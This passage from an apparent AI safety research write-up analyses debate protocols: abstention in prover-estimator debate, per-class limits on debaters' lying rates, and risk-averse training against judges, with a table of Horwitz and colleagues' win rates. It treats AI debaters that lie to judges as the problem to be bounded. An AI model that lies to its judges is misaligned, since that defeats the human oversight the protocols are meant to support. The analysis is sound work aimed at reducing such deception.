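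A protocol can also abstain. In prover-estimator debate, an estimator can defeat any argument that is too sensitive to small errors, and Buhl and colleagues treat a question as having no answer if every available argument is unstable in this way. This is safe, but it makes the system useless on those questions, even if both debaters know the answer. In the forum discussion, an author suggested protocols that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those that people judge reliably. He conceded that the method wouldn't be competitive if too many important questions were of that kind.

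### Limits for each kind of question

A developer could set a separate limit on the lying rate for each class of question. An average limit of 0.1% allows a lying rate of 10% on a class that makes up 1% of questions, whereas a separate limit of 0.1% doesn't. To be 95% confident that the rate for one class is below 0.1%, the developer must see no errors on about 3,000 test questions with known answers. Fifty classes would take 150,000 questions, and an adversary might still find a subclass with a higher lying rate within one of them.

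Training more often on a weak class may speed up learning, but it doesn't change the equilibrium, because the best policy for each question doesn't depend on the others. Horwitz and colleagues find the same limit in their risk-sensitive preference games, which replace average payoffs with measures that emphasize bad outcomes. A developer can apply such a measure to prompts, sampled responses, groups of judges or the opponent's responses, but only the last two change the equilibrium for a given prompt. Even then, every lie keeps some probability.

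In the symmetric debate game, caution about the opponent's answer has no effect on lying. The true answer does better than the false one by the same margin, m, whatever the opponent says. Under the risk measures that Horwitz and colleagues use, adding a constant to every outcome changes the risk-adjusted value by that constant, so the margin stays the same and so does the residual probability of lying.

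Training debaters to be cautious about judges can reduce lying. Suppose truth wins 90% of disagreements before half the judges and 40% before the others, so that it wins 65% on average, a margin of 0.15 over even odds. With a reference policy that lies 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.1, an ordinary debater lies 5.3% of the time. If training instead valued each answer by its result with the less favourable half of the judges, the rate would be about 0.47%. It would fall because agreeing with an honest opponent wins half the time before any judge, while contradicting one wins only 10% of the time before the less favourable half. The same caution would favour lying if the opponent usually lied.

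Horwitz and colleagues tested their approach on a dataset about the helpfulness and safety of responses. A model won a comparison only if an AI judge preferred its response and a separate model rated the response as safer. The table gives average win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts for an ordinary model and two trained with different degrees of risk aversion:

| Prompts | Ordinary training | Moderate risk aversion | Stronger risk aversion |
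|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 30.8% | 37.1% |
| Safety and preference in conflict | 33.8% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| Most severe safety problems | 57.2% | 54.8% | 60.9% |
| Less severe safety problems | 50.8% | 48.8% | 53.6% |

Stronger risk aversion helped on all four kinds of prompt, but moderate risk aversion was slightly worse than ordinary training on two of them. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from 100 samples, and the reported uncertainties on the random prompts are about as large as the improvement. The tests also measured preference and safety rather than truth.
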